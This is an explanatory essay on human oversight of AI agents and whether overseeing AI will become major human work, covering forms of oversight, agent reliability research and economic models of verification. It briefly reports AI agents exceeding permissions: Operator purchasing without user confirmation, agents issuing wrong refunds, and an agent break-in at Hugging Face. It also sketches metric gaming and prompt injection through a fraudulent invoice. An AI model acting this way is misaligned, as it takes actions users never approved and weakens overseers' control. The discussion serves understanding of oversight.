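# Human oversight of AI as future work, and whether it can keep advanced AI under control

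## What does it mean for a person to oversee an AI system?

Human oversight of artificial intelligence (AI) is any arrangement by which people direct, monitor, check, correct or stop an AI system. It has become more urgent as AI agents have spread. These systems carry out tasks over many steps and act on computers or the world, as well as answering questions. For example, an agent asked to arrange a dinner can open a browser, compare restaurants, fill in the booking form and confirm the table. Any of these steps can go wrong, and the user may find out only afterwards.

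Policymakers and companies want human oversight of AI to prevent harm, pursue ethical priorities and comply with the law, according to Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*. They note that governance frameworks require people who use high-risk AI to keep meaningful control and make the final decisions, but warn that having an overseer does not make oversight reliable. Guidelines and on-screen messages tell users to audit outputs and double-check for mistakes, but the products offer almost nothing to help them do so.

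The usual phrase for this oversight, "human in the loop", is used loosely. Axios, in *"Humans in the loop" make AI work, for now* (2025), found at least three meanings: a person who gives an AI assistant its instructions, a person to whom the system hands over at key moments, and a person who reviews the finished work. These roles leave the AI with very different amounts of freedom.

### Forms of oversight

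A company might use an AI agent to pay its invoices. The agent reads the bills that arrive by email, compares each with the purchase order and delivery record, and sends the money from the company's bank account. It might pay the same bill twice, pay for goods that never came, or send money to a fraudster who has copied a supplier's letterhead. The company can guard against this in several ways, ranging roughly from tight to loose oversight.

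In the tightest form of oversight, a person must approve each decision or action before it takes effect. Strictly, "human in the loop" refers only to this form. For example, an agent prepares a payment, and a clerk checks it and releases the money. OpenAI's Operator, an early agent for online errands, worked partly in this way. Axios reported that it could book restaurants and buy concert tickets, but it returned control to the user for login credentials and payment details.

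If a clerk needs three minutes to approve each invoice and the company receives 1,000 invoices a month, approval takes fifty hours a month. A clerk in a hurry may start rubber-stamping, which means approving an AI's decisions without examining them. A clerk who does examine them may still show automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output despite evidence that it is wrong. For example, the delivery record might be missing, but the clerk approves the invoice because the agent marked it as valid.

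Live monitoring removes the wait. With a human on the loop, the system acts on its own while a person watches and can step in. The clerk now follows a list of outgoing payments and stops any that look odd. This raises the supervision ratio, which is the number of AI systems or decisions that one person oversees. However, the clerk has to notice a problem and react before the damage is final. An instant bank transfer leaves no time for that, so the company would have to hold each payment for an hour or so. Some tasks do not allow such a delay. In remarks quoted by Axios, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, gave the example of intercepting incoming missiles. He said he had never heard anyone object to using AI for this, because the response has to be so quick.

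A company can also let the payments go through and check some of them later, by sampling or in a periodic audit. Suppose that 10 of the month's 1,000 payments are wrong. An auditor who picks 50 at random has about a 40 percent chance of finding at least one of the ten, and would have to check about 260 to raise that chance to 95 percent. Sampling is therefore a reasonable way to estimate how often an agent errs, but it is unreliable for catching a particular error, and any error it does catch is found after the money has left the account.

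Audits also need records. In an experiment described in *A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026), research agents kept a ledger linking 1.92 million reported numbers to the output files they came from. For the invoice agent, the equivalent is a log linking every payment to the order, delivery record and bank details the agent relied on.

Limits on access work even when nobody is watching the agent. The company can give it bank credentials that only allow payments to approved suppliers, cap each payment at $5,000, and let only staff change account numbers. These limits matter because the agent reads documents from strangers, and a fraudulent invoice may contain text written to look like an instruction, which the agent may follow. This kind of attack is known as prompt injection. The cap limits the loss from each such payment, but a wrong payment of $4,000 to an approved supplier still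 goes through.

The loosest form of oversight is setting goals. The finance director writes down what the agent should achieve, what it must not do and when it should stop and report, then judges the results at the end of the quarter. Much depends on the measure, because an agent judged only on the share of invoices paid on time can score perfectly while also paying every false invoice.

These forms are easy to combine, and a sensible company would probably use several at once. For example, staff might approve payments above $5,000, an auditor might sample the rest, and the bank might refuse transfers to unknown accounts. All of the forms involve verification, which means finding out whether an AI's output or action is what people wanted and is safe. They differ in when a person verifies the work and how much of it they verify.

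### Karpathy and the leash

These choices are often described as a leash, meaning the limits on what an AI may do without human approval. A tight leash allows little. Andrej Karpathy, an OpenAI co-founder who later directed AI at Tesla, gave a keynote in San Francisco in June 2025 with a slide that read "Keep AI on tight leash", as reproduced by Latent Space. John Schulman, another OpenAI co-founder, has also made a leash proposal.

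In *Software Is Changing (Again)*, Karpathy (2025) observed that in AI-assisted programming, the AI usually generates code and people verify it. An agent can produce a thousand lines instantly, but the programmer still has to make sure that the code does the right thing and adds no bugs or security holes. "I'm still the bottleneck," he said. If an agent takes one minute to write a change and a person takes twenty to check it, making the agent ten times as fast shortens the cycle only from 21 minutes to just over 20.

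Karpathy proposed two remedies. First, software should make checking faster, for example by showing additions in green and deletions in red and letting the user accept or reject them with a keystroke. Second, the programmer should ask for small, concrete steps, since a vague request makes it more likely that the result fails the check and the cycle starts again. He also thought the amount of autonomy should vary with the task. He praised products with what he called an "autonomy slider", which lets the user decide how much to hand over, from completing a single line to working freely on a whole project.

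Karpathy expected people to loosen AI's leash over roughly a decade, giving it more autonomy. He was cautious partly because of self-driving cars. In 2013 he took a half-hour ride around Palo Alto in which the car needed no intervention, but twelve years later people were still helping such cars remotely. The blog post *Karpathy Software 3.0 Talk*, by lennxa, summarises his argument as "Verification is the bottleneck". It adds lennxa's own prediction that people will some day be unable to keep hold of the leash, and that at first they will probably give it up willingly.

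Karpathy's own practice changed in much less than a decade. In October 2025 he still said of agents that "they just don't work", according to The Decoder's *Former Tesla AI chief Andrej Karpathy now codes "mostly in English"*. In November he wrote about 80 percent of his code by hand, and by December agents wrote 80 percent of it. He still advised programmers to "watch them like a hawk" when the code matters, because agents build on wrong assumptions without checking them. In March 2026 he said he had hardly typed a line of code since December (Ma, 2026, *OpenAI cofounder says he hasn't written a line of code in months*).

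That remark came from an interview on the podcast No Priors on 20 March 2026, in which Karpathy seemed to contradict his earlier advice. To get the most out of the new tools, he said, "you have to remove yourself as the bottleneck". His example was autoresearch, a system he had built in which an agent is given the code that trains a small language model and runs experiments to improve the training. *The Karpathy Loop* (Kahn, 2026) describes the setup: one file that the agent may change, one measure to improve, a fixed time limit for each experiment, and a page of plain text with instructions, prohibitions and a rule for when to stop. In two days the agent ran 700 experiments and found 20 improvements, which by Karpathy's account together sped up the training of a somewhat larger model by 11 percent. The agent corrected some settings that Karpathy, with two decades of experience, had missed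 in his own tuning.

In terms of the invoice example, he had moved from approving each payment to setting goals and limiting access. In both years he saw the person as the slow part. In 2025 he cut the AI's output down to what a person could check, and in 2026 he let an automatic measurement do the checking, where one existed. He said explicitly that autoresearch suits problems with objective measures that are easy to evaluate, and that it does not work where nobody can evaluate the result. He also limited AI's access in his private life. His home agent ran the lights, the heating and the security cameras, but he had not given it his email or calendar because he was "still a little bit suspicious" of it.

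People still have a good deal to do under this condition. *Sequoia Ascent 2026 summary* (Karpathy, 2026), which an AI model wrote from a public conversation and Karpathy then read over, describes professional programmers who supervise plans, inspect changes, write tests and manage permissions. In a mistake similar to the invoice case, an agent that built a payment system for one of Karpathy's apps matched purchases to user accounts by email address. The code looked plausible, but customers may pay with one address and log in with another. A person with some sense of how customers behave had to insist on a permanent user number.

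### How independent agents are now

Reports of how long agents can work need careful reading because they mix the time an agent runs with the time a person would need for the same work. In early 2026 Karpathy described an agent that spent 30 minutes on a video-analysis dashboard that would have filled his weekend three months before, as The Decoder's *Andrej Karpathy says programming is "unrecognizable" now that AI agents actually work* recounts. By October he was writing about agents that finish in weeks what could have taken some of the industry's most experienced people years. He added that most professionals still see only a modest benefit, and few people have such systems, according to the headline of Business Today's *Only 5,000 people have access to AI agents*. The longest run comes from the experiment Maier describes, in which 936 agents carried out and reviewed studies for twelve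 weeks while their human operators were supposed to set only the hardware, budgets and topics. Ordinary users have agents too, and One Useful Thing's *The Dot and the Swarm* describes popular personal assistants that connect to a user's email and financial records and act on them while the user is away. Most of this is testimony from enthusiastic users, which is weaker evidence than a controlled measurement of how often agents succeed at tasks of a given length.

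Karpathy returned to the bottleneck in the same October post, writing that when thousands of agents work together, people struggle to review or even understand their output. According to Business Today, he gave two examples. One was the July 2026 break-in by OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. People were still working out what had happened. The other was 722 mathematical manuscripts from an OpenAI model, which may occupy mathematicians for a while.

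### Two separate claims

People draw two predictions from this situation. One is that oversight will employ many people, because somebody has to direct, check and answer for all that machine work. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect a growing share of jobs to take this form. The other is that oversight cannot last, because people cannot keep control of systems far more capable than themselves. People who predict this fear a loss of control, in which humans can no longer direct, correct or stop the AI systems that matter. They usually have in mind superintelligence, AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, although some authors in the debate reject the concept. Research on scalable oversight aims to prevent a loss of control with methods meant to let people supervise systems more capable than they are, many of them using AI assistance.

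Whether many people will work as AI overseers is a separate question from whether they can keep AI under control. The number of overseers depends on how many decisions the agents make, what share of them people check and how long each check takes, not on whether the checks catch errors. If agents across an industry pay a million invoices a month and a person spends three minutes checking each one, the work takes 50,000 hours a month and requires about 330 clerks working 150 hours each. If people check only one invoice in a hundred, three or four clerks are enough.

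Oversight could therefore employ many people and still fail, as it would if 330 clerks approved whatever the screen showed them. It could also succeed with only a handful of people, if strict limits on access and good automatic tests left them only the doubtful cases. The predictions do affect each other through money, because a company that finds its human checks no longer catch anything has little reason to keep paying for them. A failure of oversight could therefore end the jobs as well. If the law required a person in the loop, the company might keep paying overseers long after they could no longer tell a good decision from a bad one.

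## Why might overseeing AI become a main form of human work?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton University predict that as machines become able to do more physical and mental tasks, a growing percentage of human jobs and tasks will involve controlling AI. The Knight First Amendment Institute published their essay, *AI as Normal Technology*, in April 2025. They call AI "normal" by comparison with electricity and the internet, which transformed the economy over decades. They describe this future as a median outcome and do not put a probability on it.

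### From automation to control

Narayanan and Kapoor think human labour would still be needed even if AI could one day do everything people do now. They argue that once a machine can do a task, the cost of the task usually falls sharply, and so does its value compared with human labour. People then concentrate on whatever machines cannot yet do, including tasks that do not exist today.

Controlling AI is one of the tasks people would move to. Poorly controlled AI makes too many mistakes to be worth using, so a company that wants the savings from automation also has to pay for control. In the invoice example, the agent saves the wages of the clerks who used to make the payments, but a few fraudulent payments could cost more than it saves, so the company would pay somebody to set the agent's limits, watch it and audit its work. Narayanan and Kapoor expect market forces to drive most of this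 change and want regulation to reinforce it.

People also have to tell the AI what to do. This can take a lot of effort, as it does when a company hires an outside firm to write software and has to say exactly what the software should do. The finance director would have to decide, for instance, whether the agent may pay early to earn a discount, and what it should do when a supplier changes its name. Narayanan and Kapoor expect much of the remaining human work to be at the points where one AI system hands over to another. Companies will want to remove these handovers and let AI run the whole process, but that would make the process harder for people to follow and control. Narayanan and Kapoor expect this risk to hold companies back.

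Narayanan and Kapoor envision this work as auditing and monitoring AI systems, restricting what the systems can access, and designing automatic stops. Little of it would consist of approving each decision. They think that keeping a human in the loop in this strict sense usually leads to rubber-stamping or to losing out to a less safe competitor. They also assume that AI will not become much more capable than people who use AI, which those who fear a loss of control dispute.

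People who expect this shift point to factories as a precedent. Before the Industrial Revolution, most jobs involved manual labour. Machines took over one manual task after another, and people in factories now monitor assembly lines, program robots, run quality checks and deal with breakdowns. They also do some work that needs more dexterity or thought than machines are capable of.

Narayanan and Kapoor find the same change under way among truck drivers, and quote the sociologist Karen Levy's description of the job. Truckers keep refrigerated food at the right temperature, make sure loads are secure, inspect the truck twice a day and make repairs. At the terminal they may unload the freight, talk to customers, do paperwork and spend hours waiting for an open delivery bay. Levy expects machines to take over some of these tasks, but much later than highway driving.

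These examples support the claim that jobs can survive the automation of their main task, but they are weaker evidence that the surviving work is oversight. A trucker who watches the temperature of a load is monitoring, but one who makes a repair or talks to a customer is doing work that the machine cannot do. The factory example describes what workers do now but not how many of them a factory needs.

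### Deciding, executing and delivering

Narayanan extended the argument in a July 2026 keynote at the International Conference on Machine Learning in Seoul. He published the text as *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026) in the newsletter AI as Normal Technology. His main example is software engineering, which adopted AI agents early. He divides the job into three layers, which are deciding, executing and delivering. Deciding covers finding out what customers need, planning and writing the specification. Executing is the coding and debugging. Delivering includes testing, maintenance, fitting the software into customers' systems and understanding it well enough to take responsibility for it.

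AI mainly speeds up execution, which Narayanan estimates is perhaps a third of the work. Suppose a piece of software takes 90 hours, 30 of them for coding. If an agent makes the coding ten times as fast, the total falls to 63 hours. The company could then produce the same amount of software with 30 percent fewer engineers, or 43 percent more with all of them. Even instant coding would leave 60 hours of work. Narayanan thinks deciding and delivering may take more time as coding gets faster. The savings would be larger if agents also learned to do much of the deciding and delivering.

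He compares the knowledge worker of the future to a crane operator, whose job is to understand and control a machine that does the heavy lifting. He also compares the change to the move from rowing boats to powered ships. Rowers steered as they rowed, but a modern ship may have dozens of specialised roles devoted to where it should go and how. But one crane operator can lift what would take many labourers, so total employment depends on how much more people decide to build.

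Narayanan sees effort in AI research shifting from building systems to evaluating them. AI does best at tasks whose results can be tested for correctness, and much of the work of building systems is like that. He argues that evaluation is harder to automate because it involves judging which properties are desirable. Somebody also has to evaluate general-purpose systems again for law, journalism and other uses every time they improve. He suggested that perhaps half the papers at a conference like ICML should be about evaluation, though he said he was "just throwing a number out there".

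Narayanan expects the reorganisation of work around AI to take decades, and says it has hardly begun. He compares it to the electrification of factories. Factory owners gained little from just replacing their steam engines with electric ones. It took them about 40 years to work out that electric power could be supplied wherever they wanted it, and to reorganise the factory around the assembly line.

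### How reliability was measured

The case for oversight jobs is stronger if agents keep making mistakes that people need to catch. Narayanan said in the keynote that the accuracy of leading models had risen sharply over about 24 months, while their reliability had risen by only five or ten percentage points. His own group made these measurements. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between early 2024 and mid-2026.

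Two AI agents with the same accuracy, say 70 percent of tasks completed correctly, can need very different amounts of human checking. One might succeed every time at 70 percent of the tasks and fail every time at the rest. A company could give it the tasks it can do and leave the others to staff. The other agent might have a 30 percent chance of failing at any task, so somebody would have to check all its work.

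To tell such agents apart, Rabanser and colleagues ran each task five times under the same conditions. They calculated (2p − 1)² for each task, where p is the agent's success rate, and averaged the results. An agent that always succeeds or always fails at a task scores 1 on it, and one that succeeds half the time scores 0. The first agent in the example would score 1 overall, and the second, with p = 0.7 on every task, would score about 0.16.

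This score is one part of what they call consistency, which also covers whether an agent takes similar steps and uses similar resources each time. They measured robustness by rewording the instructions, making tools fail 20 percent of the time and changing data formats. For predictability, they asked each agent how confident it was in its finished work and compared its answer with the result. The overall reliability score is the average of consistency, robustness and predictability. They reported safety separately because an average could hide a rare catastrophe.

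The tasks came from two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 tasks for a general assistant, such as finding information on the web and working with files. In τ-bench, agents handle customer service for an airline, including refunds and booking changes. Rabanser and colleagues used 26 of its 50 tasks because earlier researchers had found errors in the other 24.

Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA. Agents often failed at tasks they had solved before, and small models were frequently at least as consistent as large ones. Many models still did worse when the same request was reworded. But recent models were better at estimating their overall chance of success and broke fewer rules, although incorrect charges and refunds remained the most common violation.

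The overall figure probably understates progress somewhat, because most models already scored close to the maximum for coping with tool failures and changed formats, so those parts of the average had little room to rise. Rabanser and colleagues also acknowledge that their choice and weighting of measures are partly subjective. They covered only two benchmarks, with a single software setup for each. The latest models in their sample include GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, and developers have since released newer ones.

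On GAIA, the models' confidence did not become a noticeably better guide to which of their answers were correct, and in some recent models it became a worse one. This matters especially for the amount of oversight work. If the invoice agent gave its wrong payments low confidence, a clerk could check the 50 least certain payments out of 1,000 and catch most of the errors. If its confidence is a poor guide to which payments are wrong, the clerk has to check far more of them to catch the same number of errors.

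Checks built into a product can also fail. Rabanser and colleagues note that OpenAI's Operator once made a purchase without the user's confirmation, although it was supposed to hand control back to the user for payment. They conclude that an agent that succeeds at 90 percent of its tasks but fails unpredictably at the rest may be a useful assistant but an unacceptable autonomous system.

However, oversight jobs that depend on AI being unreliable may not last. Narayanan himself hopes that reliability will keep improving and make automation easier. Better reliability would let companies use agents for more tasks, which creates oversight work, but each task would need less checking. Whether the total amount of oversight work rises depends on which effect is larger.

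### What happened to the bank tellers

Even if one person with AI could do the work of ten, Narayanan argues, it doesn't follow that the other nine will lose their jobs. That conclusion assumes there is a fixed amount of work to do, a mistake known as the lump-of-labour fallacy. When a task gets cheaper, people often want more of it. As examples, he cites bank tellers, radiologists, translators and software engineers, whose employment he says grew or held steady despite automation.

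Bank tellers are the classic case. The first automated teller machine (ATM) at a US bank opened in 1969, and there were about 100,000 by 1990 and 400,000 by 2015, according to Conversable Economist's *ATMs and a Rising Number of Bank Tellers* (2015). The machines made branches cheaper to run, so banks opened more of them. A bank with 100 branches and 21 tellers in each could cut to 14 tellers per branch, open 50 more branches, and still employ 2,100 tellers. Bessen (2015) concluded more generally in *Toil and Technology* that new technology was moving workers to new jobs rather than replacing them entirely.

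Narayanan said that teller employment grew. *Automated Teller Machine*, from the University of Michigan's Ford School, reports that it rose from just under 300,000 in 1970 to about 600,000 in 2010. But the chief economist of the investment company Vanguard, writing in Fortune (2026), describes employment as broadly stable between 1980 and 2010. If both accounts are right, most of the growth came in the 1970s, when ATMs were still spreading slowly. In that case, ATMs mostly left teller employment unchanged over the next thirty years.

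After 2010, customers could bank by phone and had much less reason to visit a branch. The Richmond Fed, a regional arm of the US central bank, reports that the country has lost roughly 20,000 branches since the peak of more than 90,000. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics counted 339,200 teller jobs in 2025. That is over 40 percent below the Ford School's figure for 2010, while the Burning Glass Institute's *The Case of the Vanishing Teller* puts the decline at nearly 30 percent, evidently because it starts from a lower count.

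The Bureau of Labor Statistics expects the number of tellers to fall another 13 percent by 2035, to 294,500. One reason it gives is that video kiosks let a teller in one place serve customers at many machines. This raises the supervision ratio, so banks need fewer tellers.

The full history therefore fits Narayanan's argument for about three decades and then contradicts it. ATMs took over one task within the branch, and tellers benefited as the number of branches grew. Mobile banking then made the branches themselves less necessary. Demand for AI overseers could similarly grow for years while AI does parts of a job, then fall once companies redesign the process to remove the step the overseers were checking. Thirty years would still be long enough for somebody in mid-career to reach retirement. Fortune also notes that growing branches hired more loan officers, credit analysts and fraud specialists,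 so counting only tellers misses some of the new work.

Narayanan's other cases are less clear than the early history of the tellers. The AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton predicted about a decade ago that radiologists would be practically extinct within five years. Narayanan points out that their employment has grown and that they have adopted AI enthusiastically. This is strong evidence against Hinton's forecast but weaker evidence that AI created the jobs, since demand for scans can grow for other reasons, such as an ageing population.

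Narayanan has given two different accounts of translators' employment. In the keynote, he said it had remained more or less stable, although AI came close to human quality nearly a decade ago. In the Knight First Amendment Institute essay a year earlier, he and Kapoor listed translators among the few occupations with substantial job losses. Both accounts might be true if headcounts stayed level while freelancers lost work or earned less per page. But translation would then be a poor example of a profession that automation left unharmed.

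He estimates that the number of software engineers has grown roughly 10,000-fold since the days of machine code, even as successive tools made each engineer far more productive. That growth began from almost nothing and accompanied the rise of the computer industry, so we can't infer from it how much more software people will want now. His evidence on recent layoffs is more relevant. He and Kapoor looked at companies that blamed AI for cutting engineers and found that all of them were under financial pressure. He also notes that demand for programmers, whose job is mainly coding, diverged from demand for software engineers more than twenty years ago. If other professions divide in the same way, people who only carry out instructions may lose their jobs even where the profession as a whole grows.

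### Will there be mental work left to move to?

One weakness of the factory precedent is that machines that took over physical work left people with mental work to move into, but AI is taking over mental work too. A displaced bookkeeper who retrains to check an AI's accounts may find that AI can check them too.

Narayanan and Kapoor reply that human ability depends mostly on knowledge and tools, including AI, so the relevant comparison is between AI alone and people using AI. They concede that a chess player with a computer can hardly do better than follow its moves, but they expect few real jobs to become like chess. When a task needs superhuman speed, as in controlling a nuclear reactor, people build a narrow automatic tool for the fast part and keep control of the whole. This answers the objection only if their forecast is correct, because employers have less reason to keep a person who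 adds nothing to the machine's judgement.

AI can also oversee other AI. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves recommend several such methods, including language models that judge whether another system's proposed action is safe, and simple, dependable AI systems that supervise more capable ones. In their own study, Rabanser and colleagues used a language model to look for safety violations, though they list its reliability as a concern. A company could put such a judge between the invoice agent and the bank and send a clerk only the payments it flags, which would improve control and reduce the number of clerks.

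Narayanan thinks people should keep doing some of the evaluation. In the AI as Normal Technology keynote, he calls automated peer review "a trap", because researchers who let AI decide which papers are good also let it decide where the field goes. He also expects new jobs in science for people who work out what an AI's solution means, because he considers human understanding one of the purposes of science. These are good reasons for people to keep such work, but weaker evidence that they will, since he also says the research community is currently rushing in the opposite direction. He and Kapoor describe their view of AI as both a prediction and a prescription. But their forecast of oversight jobs relied mainly on market forces, and in peer review the pressure to save time seems to favour automation.

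### Work that nobody would miss

In *We Won't be Missed* (2025), the Yale economist Pascual Restrepo models a more distant future in which people still work but the economy hardly depends on them. This economy has artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defines as the knowledge of how to do every kind of valuable work with computers. Restrepo has sat on an economic advisory council of the AI company Anthropic since May 2025.

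In the model, the amount of any kind of work done is X = L + Q/α, where L is human labour, Q is the computing power devoted to the work, and α is the computing power needed to replace one unit of labour. If α is infinite, only people can do the work. Restrepo assumes that α eventually becomes finite for every kind of work and that total computing power grows without limit.

He then distinguishes bottleneck work from supplementary work. Bottleneck work has to expand for the economy to keep growing, or else its price rises without limit. He gives energy production, science and decision making as possible examples. The economy can grow indefinitely without more supplementary work, which might include the arts, hospitality and customer support. If people alone did some bottleneck work, their fixed numbers would hold back the rest of the economy, so the economy eventually uses computers for all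 bottleneck work. People may keep some supplementary work, and may also work alongside computers on bottleneck work.

Wages do not fall to zero, because a worker still saves computing power that has other uses. But no employer would pay more than the cost of replacing the worker. Suppose it takes 10 units of computing power to replace one worker, and each unit produces $5,000 of output a year. The worker can earn up to $50,000, however rich the economy becomes. With 100 such workers and 1,000 units of computing power, labour receives half of all income. With 99,000 units, the workers earn the same wages, but their share is 1 percent. In Restrepo's model, this share tends towards zero, even though total wages never fall below their level before AGI. He ends by writing that "in the AGI world, we would not be missed," which might leave people without a sense of purpose.

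Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) call the benefit to workers "much less assured" in *Discussion*, a reply to Restrepo. They note that wages have tended to fall when automation took over the most expert part of a job, and that the owners of AI might gain enough political power to change how society divides its income. They also think the transition could be slow, because even when a computer can do a task, using it may cost far more than paying a person. They cite an analysis of computer vision which found that hiring people for many tasks would remain cheaper for decades, even if the cost of automation halved every year.

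Restrepo assumes that AI systems need no human "input, guidance, or effort", so his model has no overseers. It can show what would happen to oversight jobs if AI could do the overseeing at some finite cost, but not that those jobs will disappear. If checking were the last part of a job that only people could do, overseers might earn a large premium for a while. In the model, that premium vanishes once AI can do the checking too, and wages fall to the cost of the computing power that could replace the worker.

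The outcome is different if even one essential task stays beyond computers. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) considers this possibility for physical work, which is often harder for machines than reasoning. If α remains infinite for an essential physical task, the economy still needs people to do it, however much computing power is available. The new jobs might then involve repairing pipes more than supervising software. The same reasoning would apply to oversight if some essential part of it required a person. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) makes a similar argument against Restrepo, that people "will indeed be missed" because growth depends on human verification.

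## What makes human checking scarce and valuable?

In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, a working paper from February 2026, Christian Catalini of MIT, Xiang Hui of Washington University and Jane Wu of UCLA assume, unlike Restrepo, that AI systems need human guidance. They expect agents to do more and more work at close to the cost of computing. But a company gains from that work only if someone can verify that it is what the company wanted and will take responsibility if it goes wrong. That takes experienced people's time, which is harder to buy than computing power.

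### The cost of doing the work and the cost of checking it

The model compares two costs for every task. The cost to automate, c_A, is the cost of having an agent do it:

c_A = H / (K × (A + P))

H stands for how complicated the task is, K for computing power, A for public knowledge and P for private knowledge, such as a company's own records. Doubling either the computing power or the total stock of knowledge halves the cost. Business strategy has a high H because the right answer depends on many things that are expensive to measure.

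The cost to verify, c_H, depends on people:

c_H = w × t / S

Here w is the expert's wage and S is the expert's experience. The feedback delay, t, is the time it takes to find out whether the work was right. A compiler finds some coding errors in milliseconds, while a venture capitalist may wait years to learn whether an investment was good. Experience lowers the cost because an expert can often foresee the result.

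Catalini, Hui and Wu calculate the cost to verify by multiplying a wage by a delay that can last several years. The delay covers the whole period in which an error could stay hidden and the expert would remain responsible for it, not just the time spent reading a contract. The result is therefore closer to the price of a guarantee than to a reviewer's hourly bill.

In the model, a company uses an agent if the agent's cost, c_A, is lower than the cost of a person, w. It pays for a human check if the cost of the check, c_H, is lower than its verification budget for the task, B. A company that cannot afford the check can still use the agent.

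Suppose an agent can write a code fix or draft a supply contract for 5, while a person would charge 100 for either. An expert who could check them also charges 100 and has an experience score of 2. The code fix has a feedback delay of 1, so checking it costs 100 × 1 / 2 = 50. The company has budgeted 80 for this check, so it pays for it.

The contract has a delay of 4 because its flaws may not show until a supplier misses a delivery. Checking it costs 100 × 4 / 2 = 200. The company budgets more for this check than for checking the code fix, since a mistake would be more serious, but the budget is only 150. The agent's draft is still 95 cheaper than a person's, so the company may use the contract unchecked.

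### How much of the agents' work counts

In the model, agents add to production only as far as people can afford to check them:

L_m = T_m + s_v × L_a

The capacity for measurable work, meaning work whose results people can record and score, is L_m = T_m + s_v × L_a. T_m is the time people spend on such work, L_a is the agents' labour, and s_v is the verifiable share, the fraction of that labour people have the resources to check. Suppose people contribute 10 units of work and agents contribute 1,000, of which 30 percent is verifiable. The capacity is 10 + 0.3 × 1,000 = 310. If the number of agents doubles but the verifiable share falls to 15 percent, the capacity is still 310.

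The verifiable share comes from the two costs:

s_v = the share of tasks for which c_A < w and c_H < B

Catalini, Hui and Wu also define a "measurability gap", the difference between what agents can do and what people can afford to check:

Δm = m_A − m_H

In this equation, m_A is the share of tasks for which c_A < w, and m_H is the share for which c_H < B. Suppose an economy has ten tasks. Agents are cheaper than people at six of them, and people can check five at a cost below B, but only three tasks meet both conditions. The verifiable share is then 0.3, and the gap is 0.6 − 0.5 = 0.1.

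Three of the six tasks that agents would take over are too expensive to check. The gap is only 0.1 because it also counts the two tasks that people can check but agents cannot do cheaply. Catalini, Hui and Wu acknowledge that the gap can be negative, and that the risk comes from the share of unchecked tasks, m_A − s_v, which is 0.3 here. They sometimes define the verifiable share as a share of all tasks (three in ten) and sometimes as a share of the tasks given to agents (three in six), so anyone measuring it would have to choose one definition.

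### Four zones of work

The two conditions divide all work into four zones. The names in the table come from the paper, and the examples are invented.

| Zone | Is an agent cheaper than a person? | Can people afford to check the result? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe Industrial | Yes | Yes | Fixing a bug in a program |
| Runaway Risk | Yes | No | Drafting a long supply contract |
| Human Artisan | No | Yes | Repairing a leaking pipe |
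| Pure Tacit | No | No | Settling an old family dispute |

Cheaper computing moves tasks from people to agents. In a simplified version of the model, tasks have a difficulty i between 0 and 1, and c_A = i / K, where K is computing power. Doubling K therefore doubles the share of tasks that agents can take over, until it reaches all of them. Pipe repair would then move to the Safe Industrial zone, and the family dispute to the Runaway Risk zone. In this model, cheaper computing does not lower the cost of human checking.

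Three other changes can bring the cost of checking the contract within the budget of 150. If better records revealed problems with the contract after a delay of 2 instead of 4, checking it would cost 100. An expert with the same wage and an experience score of 3 could check it for about 133. A law that made the company pay for its mistakes might raise the budget above 200. Checking can also become more expensive, for example if companies stop training junior staff and experience becomes scarcer.

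MIT Sloan's *In tomorrow's AI economy, what's the role of humans?* (2026), a press release about the paper, describes the time people need for checking as "fixed by biology". The equation leaves more room for improvement, because both the feedback delay and the checkers' experience can change. Catalini, Hui and Wu recommend investing in both, with software that condenses an agent's behaviour into a few signals an expert can read, and with simulated cases for people to practise on.

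### Why high pay and skipped checks go together

Human steering and checking become more valuable in the model as agents do more of the rest. Total effective labour combines the two:

L_E = L_n^(1−α) × L_m^α

L_n is the time people spend on steering and checking, multiplied by their experience. L_m is the amount of measurable work, and α is a number between 0 and 1 that sets its importance. If α is one half, effective labour is the square root of L_n × L_m. With 1 unit of steering and checking and 100 units of measurable work, effective labour is 10. If measurable work rises to 400 units while steering and checking stays at 1, effective labour rises to 20, and each small addition to steering and checking is worth twice as much as before. Companies then compete for the people who can steer and check.

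Rising pay can make checking too expensive, though. Suppose an expert with twice the experience charges four times as much, 400 instead of 100. In the invented example, checking the contract would now cost 400 × 4 / 4 = 400, and checking even the code fix would cost 100, more than its budget of 80. Catalini, Hui and Wu call this a "verification cost disease". A company would avoid it by keeping the cheaper expert where possible, so the problem mainly affects work that only the best people can judge.

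Whether a company pays such prices depends largely on who bears the cost of a mistake. Suppose a contract has a 4 percent chance of containing a flaw that would cost $10,000, and a $200 check would certainly find it. The expected loss is $400, so a company that bears the whole loss should pay for the check. If its customers and partners would bear three quarters of the loss, the company expects to lose only $100. It then saves money by skipping the check, even though the check costs less than the total expected loss.

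High pay and unchecked work can therefore exist at the same time in different industries. Hospitals, banks and defence contractors face large penalties for failure, so they bid for scarce experts. Where harm is spread thinly or the law is weak, budgets fall and agents work unchecked. Catalini, Hui and Wu expect many of the best-paid experts to work at a few firms with enough capital to guarantee results and cover large losses, while the rest of the market gets automation without a guarantee.

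There is some early evidence of a market for guarantees. Catalini, Hui and Wu note that ElevenLabs launched an insured AI voice agent in February 2026, after a certification process that included simulated attacks. The simulations gave insurers an estimate of how the agent fails, which they could use to price the risk. But a guarantee based on such tests may not require anyone to listen to individual calls, so the market could grow without employing many checkers.

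The paper calls the harm from unchecked work the "Trojan Horse" externality. An externality is a cost that falls on people other than those who cause it. Its size is:

X = (1 − τ) × (1 − s_v) × L_a

The alignment term, τ, runs from 0 to 1 and measures how closely the agents' work matches what people intended. Suppose agents contribute 1,000 units of work, half of it is unverifiable and alignment is 0.9. The harmful part is then 0.1 × 0.5 × 1,000 = 50 units. This work is dangerous because it looks like good work for a while. A program might pass every test and still contain a security hole, and a trading agent might earn steady returns by taking a small risk of an enormous loss.

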